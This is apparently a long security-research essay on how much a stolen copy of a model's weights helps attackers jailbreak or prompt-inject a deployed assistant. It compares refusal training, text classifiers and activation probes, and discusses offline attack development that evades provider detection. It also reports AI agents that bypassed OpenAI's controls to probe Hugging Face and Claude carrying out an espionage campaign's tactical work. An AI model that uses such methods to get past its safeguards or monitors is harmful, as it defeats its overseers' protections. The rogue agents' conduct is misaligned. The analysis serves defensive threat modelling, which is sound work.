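
Hayase and colleagues needed only token probabilities to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI has since restricted access to them, so this kind of attack depends on what each service still returns.

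A fine-tuning service may also reveal this loss. Some providers let customers submit example inputs with ideal replies, then train a private version of the model on them. Training usually minimises the same loss as GCG, with the ideal reply in place of the agreeable opening. If the service reports the loss before training has changed the model much, a customer can submit a draft attack as the input and the wanted response as the reply, and learn how likely the model was to give that response. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Labunets and others on attacks through fine-tuning interfaces among the evidence that prompt injection works on real products.

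The fine-tuning service returns a loss for each example but no gradient, so the attacker still has to guess edits or take them from a surrogate model. A provider can block this attack by hiding the loss, reporting it less precisely or not offering fine-tuning for its strongest models. The loss also comes from the model offered for fine-tuning, which may differ from the one behind the insurer's assistant.

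An attacker may also be able to recover part of the weights from a service's outputs. In its last step, a language model turns a list of d internal numbers, h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = Wh + b

A language model computes its token scores as Wh, where h is a list of d internal numbers and W is a weight matrix. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. If d is 4,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can vary in at most 4,000 independent ways. Someone who collects somewhat more than 4,000 complete lists of token probabilities can therefore work out d and recover W up to an unknown change of coordinates. The change stays unknown because Wh = (WM)(M⁻¹h) for any invertible matrix M, so every choice of M gives the same outputs.

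In this example, W contains 400 million numbers, which is a lot to learn from queries but a small part of a model with many billions of weights. With W alone, the attacker can't run the model or calculate gradients for an input, because the text affects h only through the earlier layers, which remain hidden. This kind of extraction also needs complete probability lists, or enough partial ones to reconstruct them, and a service that returns only text provides neither directly. For attacking a deployed system, W is much less useful than a closely related model that the attacker can run in full.

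### Which attacks gain most from an exact copy

An exact copy helps least with attacks that persuade a model in ordinary language. One participant in Gray Swan's competition submitted 63 near-identical versions of an attack that told the agent it was inside a simulation, and between them they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker could have developed this attack on almost any model. Similarly, a letter that convinces several other models that the claim is valid will probably have a good chance of convincing the insurer's model too.

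An exact copy helps most with strings fitted to one model by gradient-based search, especially when the attacker has few attempts. Suppose 44% of the strings that work on a base model also work on the insurer's fine-tuned version, as the average from GCG suggests, and that they succeed or fail independently. An attacker who can send one letter then has a 44% chance of success, and one who can send five, each with a different string, has about a 94% chance. If the insurer's model is much more robust than any free surrogate and only 5% of strings transfer, five letters give a 23% chance. The advantage of a copy therefore also grows with the robustness of the target.

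A copy is also more useful when the attacker can't query the target. An outsider can test draft attacks on a commercial model through an ordinary account, but not on a developer's unreleased model or one that a government runs on a closed network. In those cases, the attacker must either steal the weights or rely on a surrogate that may be much weaker than the target.

Because many attacks transfer between models, defenders can also use small models to detect them. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large open models and tried them on six much smaller ones, the largest with about a billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the small models gave unsafe replies to jailbreaks often enough to provide a useful warning. The researchers then built a filter that sends each prompt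 to small models first and has a classifier read the prompt and their replies. Compared with a classifier that reads only the prompt, it reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% for GCG and AutoDAN, although the improvement varied widely. Such a filter should work best against persuasion that succeeds on many models. It would probably be weaker against a string that works only on the victim's model, which is the kind of attack that an exact copy makes easier to find.

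## How much of the deployed system does a thief hold?

The filter that Cai and colleagues built sits in front of the model and uses none of its weights, so a thief who copied the weights would not have the filter. The same is true of most protections on commercial services. Some newer protections, though, depend on the main model's internal state, which a thief can reproduce.

OpenAI is a useful example because it has described its protections in some detail. Its July 2026 safety report covers the GPT-5.6 models. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026) describe changes for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that it released in September.

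### The layers around GPT-5.6 and Astra

| Layer | Where it is | What a thief with the main model's weights has |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The main model's weights | All of it |
| System prompt | Text that the service adds to each request | Nothing, unless the prompt leaks |
| Activation classifiers, which read the model's internal state | A small separate set of weights | The internal state, but not the classifier |
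| Input and output classifiers, which read text | Separate models | Nothing |
| Tools and retrieved data | The operator's software and databases | Nothing |
| Cross-conversation review | The provider's records, software and staff | Nothing |

A thief can calculate how likely the copy is to refuse any draft prompt. Getting past refusals has become harder, since Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The copy includes this stricter behaviour, but OpenAI's systems decide which users get it. A jailbreak that works on the copy's ordinary behaviour might therefore fail on the service if OpenAI has already flagged the account.

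The system prompt can contain rules that determine whether an attack succeeds. OpenAI puts its rules for when a model must ask for confirmation in the system message, partly so it can change them quickly, and lets developers set their own. The insurer might require a clerk's approval for payments above a certain amount, and the thief would not find that amount in the weights.

Two kinds of model check the text of GPT-5.6 conversations. A fast classifier decides whether the text concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, the safety reasoner, compares the text with OpenAI's policy and blocks high-risk answers. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combination caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Neither model is part of GPT-5.6's weights, but OpenAI describes the safety reasoner as similar to GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open-weight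 model that an attacker can download. The best algorithms in *Claudini* got past GPT-OSS-Safeguard with 75% to 80% of requests. OpenAI doesn't explain how similar the two models are, so that result is only a rough guide to how well such attacks would work on the safety reasoner.

For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. These would matter more to the insurer than a biology filter. But OpenAI designed them to catch a model that oversteps its instructions, and a payment on a convincing false claim might look like ordinary work.

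A thief can build a mock assistant around the copy to imitate the insurer's tools and data, but would have to guess the details. Imitating cross-conversation review would require knowing what the provider has recorded about an account. OpenAI has given Astra's monitors more context for users it considers high-risk.

OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input. Getting an input past the stolen model's refusals is therefore weak evidence that it will also get past the classifiers.

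### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Claude's protections show how much each layer contributes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules that separates permitted from forbidden content. For example, the rules might permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training writes many example questions and answers for each rule. Anthropic then adds variations, such as translations and rewrites in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains two classifiers on the result. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

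Anthropic first tested a prototype of its classifiers with 183 active participants, who spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. None found a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. An improved version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded in an automated test without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them.

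The 3,700-hour public bounty programme ran for a week in February 2025 and produced one universal jailbreak. Nobody answered all eight questions until the sixth day. Participants had some advantages that real attackers would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have fixed weaknesses as people found them.

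### Refusals are the easier layer

Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of prompts from the prototype test against systems with different protections. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model would typically give.

| Protection | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
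| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because participants had reworded their questions to avoid the safeguards and so asked for something milder. Refusal training stopped about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier then stopped about six sevenths of the rest. The prototype's strictness exaggerates this difference, but the improved classifiers did even better on the sample while refusing only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. (Participants had not written their prompts to beat the improved classifiers, so that comparison favours them.)

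Davies and colleagues at AISI say that human attackers, too, routinely get past safety training but struggle with dedicated classifiers. BPJ needed only a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the main model's refusals, but hundreds of thousands of queries to get past the classifiers.

The main model's weights therefore help most against the layer that outsiders can already attack most easily. An attacker with the classifier's weights could calculate an exact score for every draft without triggering any flags, instead of learning only whether the service blocked it. The classifier may also be easier to run than the main model, because Anthropic built its improved classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected. OpenAI says it protects its model weights with access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing data, but does not specify whether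 this includes the classifiers' weights.

The classifier is the better target only if it would block what the attacker is trying to do. An attacker who wants a false insurance claim paid would mainly have to persuade the assistant's main model, so a copy of that model would help more than a copy of a weapons classifier. The gap between the layers may also be narrowing, as Astra's higher refusal rate suggests.

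### Classifiers that read the model's internal state

Anthropic's newer classifiers depend partly on the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that beat the older design. Attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text, or had the model answer in code words that the output classifier could not understand without seeing the question. These attacks made the model less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

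Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the question. It then added a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the values the main model computes as it processes text. If ψ is the list of those values, the probe calculates

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here W is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The main model computes ψ anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

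final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

According to Anthropic, the whole system adds only about 1% to computing costs.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each stage of the design with human attackers. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk when a single attack got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
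|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last design survived an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, but too few vulnerabilities were found to show that it is the strongest. If it were as vulnerable as the design with the small classifier, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one high-risk vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, the chance would be about 12%. Experts outside the programme also found universal jailbreaks for the design with the small classifier, using automated tools and a lot of effort. BPJ's success against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November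 2025 was probably against an earlier design than the probe system, which Anthropic began testing on live traffic in December.

#### What the probe changes for a thief

A thief with Claude's weights could calculate ψ for any input, but would lack the probe's parameters, W and b. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B would have fewer than 190,000 weights, compared with the model's 27 billion. A thief who also copied the probe could reproduce the first check on all traffic and more than half of the weighting in the final score. Without the probe, the thief could train a substitute on the stolen model, but would not have Anthropic's training data or know how closely the substitute matched the original.

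Researchers at Anthropic have also tried building a classifier by reusing part of the main model and retraining only the rest. Their best method added one layer's worth of computing and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computing by about 25%. Someone who stole the main model would already have most of such a classifier.

The activation classifiers on the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, pause a suspicious answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because the models' internal patterns differ. A thief with an exact copy of the model can therefore see the patterns its classifiers read, which an attacker working on a surrogate cannot. This makes the main model's weights more valuable to steal than they were when all classifiers read only text.

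Some evidence suggests that simple probes fail badly when attackers adapt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe on a middle layer of a model, which blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts, and another on an early layer, which blocked 21%. Neither blocked any of the prompts that an adaptive attack had altered. The early-layer probe was better at telling apart two collections of harmless text than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it was partly detecting topics. Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which reads all layers, let through only about 1.4% of a set of recorded jailbreak attempts. But the people who wrote those attempts were not trying to beat this probe, and someone with the model's weights could try to.

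### An attack on several layers at once

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) protected Qwen3-14B, an open model, with an input classifier and an output classifier, each smaller than the model, and tested attacks against it. They set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a higher rate than most services could accept. An existing attack that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques often worked on the unprotected model, but never got a fully harmful answer through the protected system on their set of unambiguously dangerous requests.

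STACK develops a jailbreak for each layer and then combines them. The researchers measured the share of dangerous requests for which the system returned an answer with the highest possible harm rating.

| Attacker's access | Success |
|---|---|
| Can query the target and see which layer blocked each attempt | 71% |
| Full access to a stand-in system, no testing on the target | 33% |

The attacker who succeeded 33% of the time had none of the target's weights and sent it no test queries, so even a well-layered system offers limited protection against attacks prepared elsewhere. The 71% success rate depended on the attacker knowing which layer had blocked an attempt. Claude Opus 4's interface revealed this at the time, but a provider can hide it.

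McKenzie and colleagues did not test an attacker who has stolen only the main model. That attacker would have an exact copy of one layer and stand-ins for the others. The design of STACK suggests that the copy would add little, because STACK was optimised to beat the classifiers and used the existing persuasion attack on the main model, which does not use feedback from the model. The copy could still help against the output classifier, which sees only the main model's answer. The attacker has to get the main model to write text that fools this classifier, and could use the copy to check whether the model writes it.

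These results come from a small model and from classifiers that the researchers made by giving an open model a few examples. Anthropic's classifiers have had much more training and testing, so an attacker would probably do worse against them.

### Differences between the copy and the service

Even the exact weights can behave differently under a different system prompt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this on seven open models in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They prepared three types of attack, including PAIR, on each model without a system prompt. They then resent the same text with a system prompt that gave the model one of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted. These prompts did not concern safety, and none of the models answered harmful requests without a jailbreak.

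In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. One attack got Llama 2 7B to answer 58% of requests, up from 2%, while another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. The researchers also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared, of the kind people might use for everyday tasks. An attack that worked on 14% of requests without a system prompt worked on 4% to 64% with these, depending on the prompt.

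A thief who tests an attack on the copy without the insurer's system prompt could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its chances of success. The thief could reduce this error by trying each draft with many plausible prompts and keeping the drafts that work with most of them. An outsider who attacks the insurer's assistant directly doesn't have this problem, because the assistant always uses its real prompt. Park and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller on the largest models.

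The thief may also not know how much randomness the service uses when choosing words. Park and colleagues ran their main tests without randomness. When they varied the randomness in separate tests, the system prompt still affected whether attacks succeeded, though the pattern depended on the attack.

The stolen copy and the deployed model may also differ in numerical precision. A provider may round the weights to save memory, and a thief who is short of chips may have to round them further. Rounding slightly changes the probability of each word, which can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally likely, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. Attacks that only just work on the copy are the most likely to fail on the deployed system for this reason. Park and colleagues kept precision fixed, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

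The deployed system might not send the attacker's message to the model that was stolen. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, and an operator can use a small model for simple requests and a larger one for the rest. ChatGPT also lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Someone who steals GPT-5.6 Sol may find that the insurer uses Luna, the smallest version, for claim letters. The stolen copy may also be out of date by the time of the attack.

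The service can also have weaknesses that the stolen copy lacks. During Anthropic's prototype test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues initially thought one participant had found a universal jailbreak, but traced the result to this error. The participant could find the error by probing the service, but someone studying only Claude's weights could not have, because it was in the software around the model.

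## What does the victim fail to see when an attack is developed offline?

An attacker who works on a stolen copy of the weights sends the provider nothing until the attack is finished, so the provider sees none of the drafts. Probing the live service can uncover flaws that the weights don't contain, such as the programming error in Anthropic's prototype, but the provider receives every draft, including the ones that fail. How much secrecy helps the attacker depends on what providers learn from the drafts and how quickly they act on it.

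### What live probing gives away

Besides flags on single exchanges, a provider can notice patterns across many, such as requests that arrive faster than a person could type. Investigators can also link accounts or websites that seem unrelated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes about 70 news sites that looked independent until investigators used their shared hosting to trace them to one Claude account.

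The provider may also learn the technique. In another of Anthropic's cases, an organisation that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different extraction technique. Most failed, and the organisation used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The test gave Anthropic a record of every technique and whether it worked. Anthropic has since added protections against some common extraction techniques, but it did not stop the larger campaign from starting.

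Attackers sometimes reveal their plans and identities too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, and the reports revealed how they were thinking about security. In a hacking case, Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

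A provider with many such cases can compare them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the behaviour of banned Claude users with MITRE ATT&CK, a database of hacking techniques. The analysis covered 832 accounts from a single year (Anthropic, 2026). Its results challenge some traditional assumptions, such as the idea that a person's technical skill or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are. But no provider sees everything, because attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2026).

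### How quickly providers notice

The best-documented detection is Anthropic's discovery in mid-September 2025 of a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

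The group's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and added the attack pattern to its other safeguards. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so it does not show how long the group went unnoticed.

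A single blocked request can also lead investigators to a larger operation. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts that month, but the operator regained access within days.

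Other cases took longer to detect or depended on outsiders. The network of 70 news sites had published at least 8,913 articles before Anthropic shut down its account, but few real readers had seen them. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators. In March 2026, thieves took an access key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 of model credits over three weeks. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that METR did not notice immediately because it normally uses models heavily and had set no spending limit on the key.

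Threat reports make monitoring look better than it is, because providers can only describe the operations they found. Most of these operations depended on continued access to the service, which gave the provider weeks or months of activity to examine. An outsider who wants the insurer's assistant to pay one false claim might succeed with far less activity. PAIR needed about 121 queries per success on GPT-4, counting failed attempts, and a provider might never examine so few messages if they seemed ordinary. Developing such a short attack on a stolen copy would add little secrecy, but it would add much more for an attack like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which triggers flags throughout its search.

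### What a stolen copy hides

With the weights, an attacker can do this whole search in private, which changes what the provider can learn.

| What the provider could learn | Attack developed on the live service | Attack developed on a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| That someone is preparing an attack | Often, from flags and patterns | Only if it discovers the theft |
| Who is preparing it | Sometimes, from accounts and conversations | Only from the theft or the delivery |
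| The technique | Sometimes before the attack | Usually only after the attack |
| What the attack did | From tool logs and other records | From the same records |

The loss of attribution could matter most to a state. In September 2026, three US agencies publicly blamed six companies based in China for campaigns to copy American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Those campaigns involved millions of exchanges, whereas investigators of a single false claim would have only one letter and the bank account that received the money, although the account could be a strong lead.

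Someone who develops an attack on a public model is just as hard for the provider to see as someone who uses stolen weights, so stolen weights add secrecy only when attacks on public models transfer badly to the target. The developer of a public model may not see attacks being developed on it either. Mindgard told Moonshot that it had jailbroken Kimi 2.6, but CBS News notes that, because the model is open-weight, people could do the same without the company knowing.

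The finished attack must still reach the live system. The insurer will probably keep the claim letter, and its logs should show which tools the assistant used and where the money went. A classifier that checks tool use, like those OpenAI added for Astra, may stop or flag the payment. If investigators find the letter, the provider can test its models against the attack and train them to resist it. The thief may therefore get only one use out of months of secret work.

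These records help only if someone examines them. In July 2026, AI agents that had bypassed OpenAI's controls broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the agents had compromised two user accounts and probed the site as early as May 13. An independent researcher later found evidence of this probing, which Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called a clear warning sign. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. If a false claim looks like an ordinary payment, the insurer may likewise have a complete record of the attack without knowing it happened.

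### How long secret software exploits last

A thief who keeps an attack for later risks losing it. The closest comparison is with zero-day exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws nobody has publicly fixed. Governments and criminals keep some of these exploits secret for future use. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied how long they last, using data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all from one group of exploit developers.

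The average life expectancy was 6.9 years from the initial discovery of the flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated it with a model that assumes a constant risk of exposure, however old the exploit is. Under that assumption, the share still secret after t years is

e^(−t/6.9)

The formula predicts that about 87% of exploits are still secret after one year and 48% after five. The actual exploits became public somewhat faster at first, with a quarter public within 1.51 years instead of the predicted fifth. Another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. Exploits the group had bought from others stayed secret for only 1.4 years on average.

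Independent rediscovery was rare over short periods. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the collection in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. Ablon and Bogart suggest that there may be so many flaws that two groups seldom find the same one, or that each flaw is very hard to find. They also think a few spare exploits may be enough for an attacker.

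Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may be unusual. The dataset also measures how often flaws become public, whereas a government with a secret exploit may care more about whether a rival has secretly found the same flaw. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller named Brown gave a much shorter estimate, saying that in his experience exploits last about a year on average, ranging from one month to three years. He said patching and disclosure had become much more common in recent years, which could explain part of the difference.

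### Would an attack on a model last as long?

Attacks on commercial models probably stop working sooner, mainly because developers keep replacing the models. Ablon and Bogart found a similar effect in software, where programmers sometimes removed a flaw by rewriting the code without knowing the flaw was there. Retraining may often remove flaws from AI models in the same way, since it changes many behaviours at once. The cases in Anthropic's 2026 report span about eight months and involve four successive versions of Claude Opus (4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5).

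Suppose a developer replaces its model three times a year and half of all working attacks survive each replacement. After a year, 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the attacks would still work, while 87% of software exploits would still be secret. The replacement and survival rates are both assumptions, and the survival rate could be much higher for persuasive attacks than for strings fitted to one set of weights. Keeping spare attacks also protects an attacker less than it does in software. Three independent software exploits, each with a 13.5% chance of exposure within a year, have only about a 0.25% chance of all being exposed, but three attacks fitted to the same model could all fail when the developer replaces it.

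Developers and their partners also search for weaknesses continuously. AISI's red team has tested leading companies' safeguards for two years and has found jailbreaks for every model it tested, though it says some safeguards now take more time and skill to break. AISI shared Boundary Point Jailbreaking with Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing it, so both companies could work on defences before attackers read about it. A developer has the same weights as the thief, so it can also run gradient searches on its own model and train against whatever it finds.

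However, red teams may not look for the attack the thief has. Much of their published work concerns help with biological weapons and hacking, and a search for jailbreaks in those areas might never produce a letter that gets an insurer to pay a false claim. Two teams using GCG are also unlikely to find the same string, because it searches among an enormous number of possible strings. A fix for one string may not stop others, because a general method such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking can produce new ones.

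Such a method may therefore last much longer than any attack it produces, but this helps an outsider more than a thief. After an update, the outsider can run the same search on the new model through an ordinary account, while the thief has only the old weights. The thief could reuse the old attacks, which keeps the work secret but may fail. Adapting them with a few live queries or stealing the new weights would give the victim another chance to notice.

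Some targets change slowly. A company may keep using an old model because its software is built around that model, and providers often sell several versions at once. When the Chinese developer Zhipu found that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable were too strong for its copying campaign, it switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's model. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if no one maintains the product any more. A model on a closed government network could become a similar target if nobody updates it, and an attack on it might last as long as a software exploit.

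### If the owner discovers the theft

Offline work also stays secret only if the theft goes unnoticed. A thief has to break into a developer's systems or recruit an insider, then copy the weights. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, and a developer that limits and monitors outgoing data might notice the transfer. But Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who took more than a terabyte from a technology company, so a model's size doesn't guarantee its safety. In another breach, criminals began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. A developer that needed ten days to map an intrusion, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, could learn about the theft long after the weights had been copied.

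Cases of stolen access keys give a rough idea of how long a theft can go unnoticed. The thieves in METR's case had three weeks, and Anthropic describes two other groups that used stolen keys, one for about three weeks and the other for about a month. Weight thieves might have longer because they run the stolen copy on their own hardware, whereas using a stolen key runs up a bill on the victim's account.

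Even three weeks could be enough to prepare an attack. The exploit developers Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and 71% of exploits took a month or less. Some gradient searches in *Claudini* needed about an hour of computing, although a thief would also have to get the model running and guess how the victim had set up its assistant. The thief would have a better chance attacking soon after the theft than saving the attack for a crisis years later. Ablon and Bogart similarly recommend that planners rely on a particular software zero-day mostly for short-term operations.

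A developer that discovers the theft can't get the copy back, but it can make the copy less useful. It could move customers to a different model, train the current one against attacks it finds on its own copy, or set its classifiers to block more. Each option has a drawback. For example, a replacement may be less capable, and stricter classifiers block more requests from honest customers. The developer may not even know whether the thief wants to attack its customers, sell the model or simply use it. The insurer, which rents the model, could require a clerk to approve every payment for a while, but only if the developer tells it about the theft.

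## How reliable must an exploit be for a planned military or intelligence operation?

A thief may have only weeks before the owner discovers the theft, and has to decide when an attack is good enough to use. That depends on the consequences of failure. If the insurer's assistant rejects a false claim, a criminal can write another letter. But if a government uses a model to sort incoming reports for an intelligence analyst, an enemy who wants it to rank one warning last on one particular night may get only a single attempt.

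### One attempt or thousands

Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, thinks that someone who has taken one hacking course can carry out an untargeted cyberattack, but that achieving a specific effect at a specific time is often quite hard. He compares this to theft in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. Almost anyone can smash a car window on a dark street and run off with a handbag, but taking the bag from one particular car at 2 pm while it is moving is much harder, especially if other people's plans depend on it.

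A success rate that suits a criminal can be useless to someone planning a military or intelligence operation. On one benchmark of prompt injections, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). At 0.2%, a criminal who makes 10,000 attempts on similar targets can expect about 20 successes, and it doesn't matter which attempts succeed. A planner with only one attempt has a 1 in 500 chance.

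How reliable the attack has to be depends on the stakes. If success is worth V, failure costs L and the attack works with probability p, an attempt is worth making when

p > L / (V + L)

If the loss from failure would equal the gain from success, an attack is worth attempting only if its probability of success, p, exceeds 50%. If the loss would be nine times the gain, p must exceed 90%, and if it would be 99 times the gain, p must exceed 99%. A criminal loses almost nothing when one letter fails, so a very low p is enough. A military or intelligence planner may lose surprise and months of preparation, and if soldiers are relying on the attack, some may die when it fails.

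### Why a published rate is not the planner's chance

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines a study that reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG. The 89% figure used the best of 392 answers to each request, while the 31% figure used one answer. With 392 tries, even an attack that works only 1% of the time on a request almost always counts as a success.

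They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. Someone who gets only one attempt can't benefit from repetition.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether any particular attack is reliable. An average of 0.2% could mean that one attack in 500 always works and the rest never do, or that each of the 500 works once in 500 attempts. A planner could have a dependable attack only in the first case, and only after identifying which one works.

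The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%, so some of the test cases must have been much harder than others. Gray Swan's competition showed the same unevenness, since attacks that had already beaten Opus 4.5 worked at least half the time when repeated. A planner would start from attacks like these and so have better odds than the average suggests, but a 50% chance is still poor for an operation that can't be repeated.

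Errors in judging the answers can also distort a low rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

reported rate = d × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where d is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If d is 80%, f is 5% and the true rate is 1%, the reported rate is 5.75%, nearly six times too high. This problem is smaller for a thief who wants an action, because the copy either ranks the warning last or it doesn't.

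An exploit's success rate also depends on the system around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. Citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat also reports that safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that OpenAI's figures, such as 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, are averages over OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach at a real company.

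### How many tests give confidence?

To find out how reliable one particular attack is, the planner has to run it many times. If an attack works with probability r and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is rⁿ. To be 95% confident that an attack works at least 99% of the time, the planner needs a run of successes so long that a 99% attack would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

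n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07

That means 299 successes without a failure. Other standards need very different numbers.

| Reliability to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that an exploit works at least 99% of the time takes 299 runs if none fail, or 473 if one does. The exploit has to be better than 99% reliable to have a good chance of passing. One that works 99.9% of the time gets through 299 runs without a failure about 74% of the time.

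An attacker who tests on the live system sends all of these tests to the victim, and each success has a real effect. The insurer would pay 299 false claims, and the analyst would have 299 chances to notice a warning at the bottom of the list. A thief with a stolen copy can run the tests in private.

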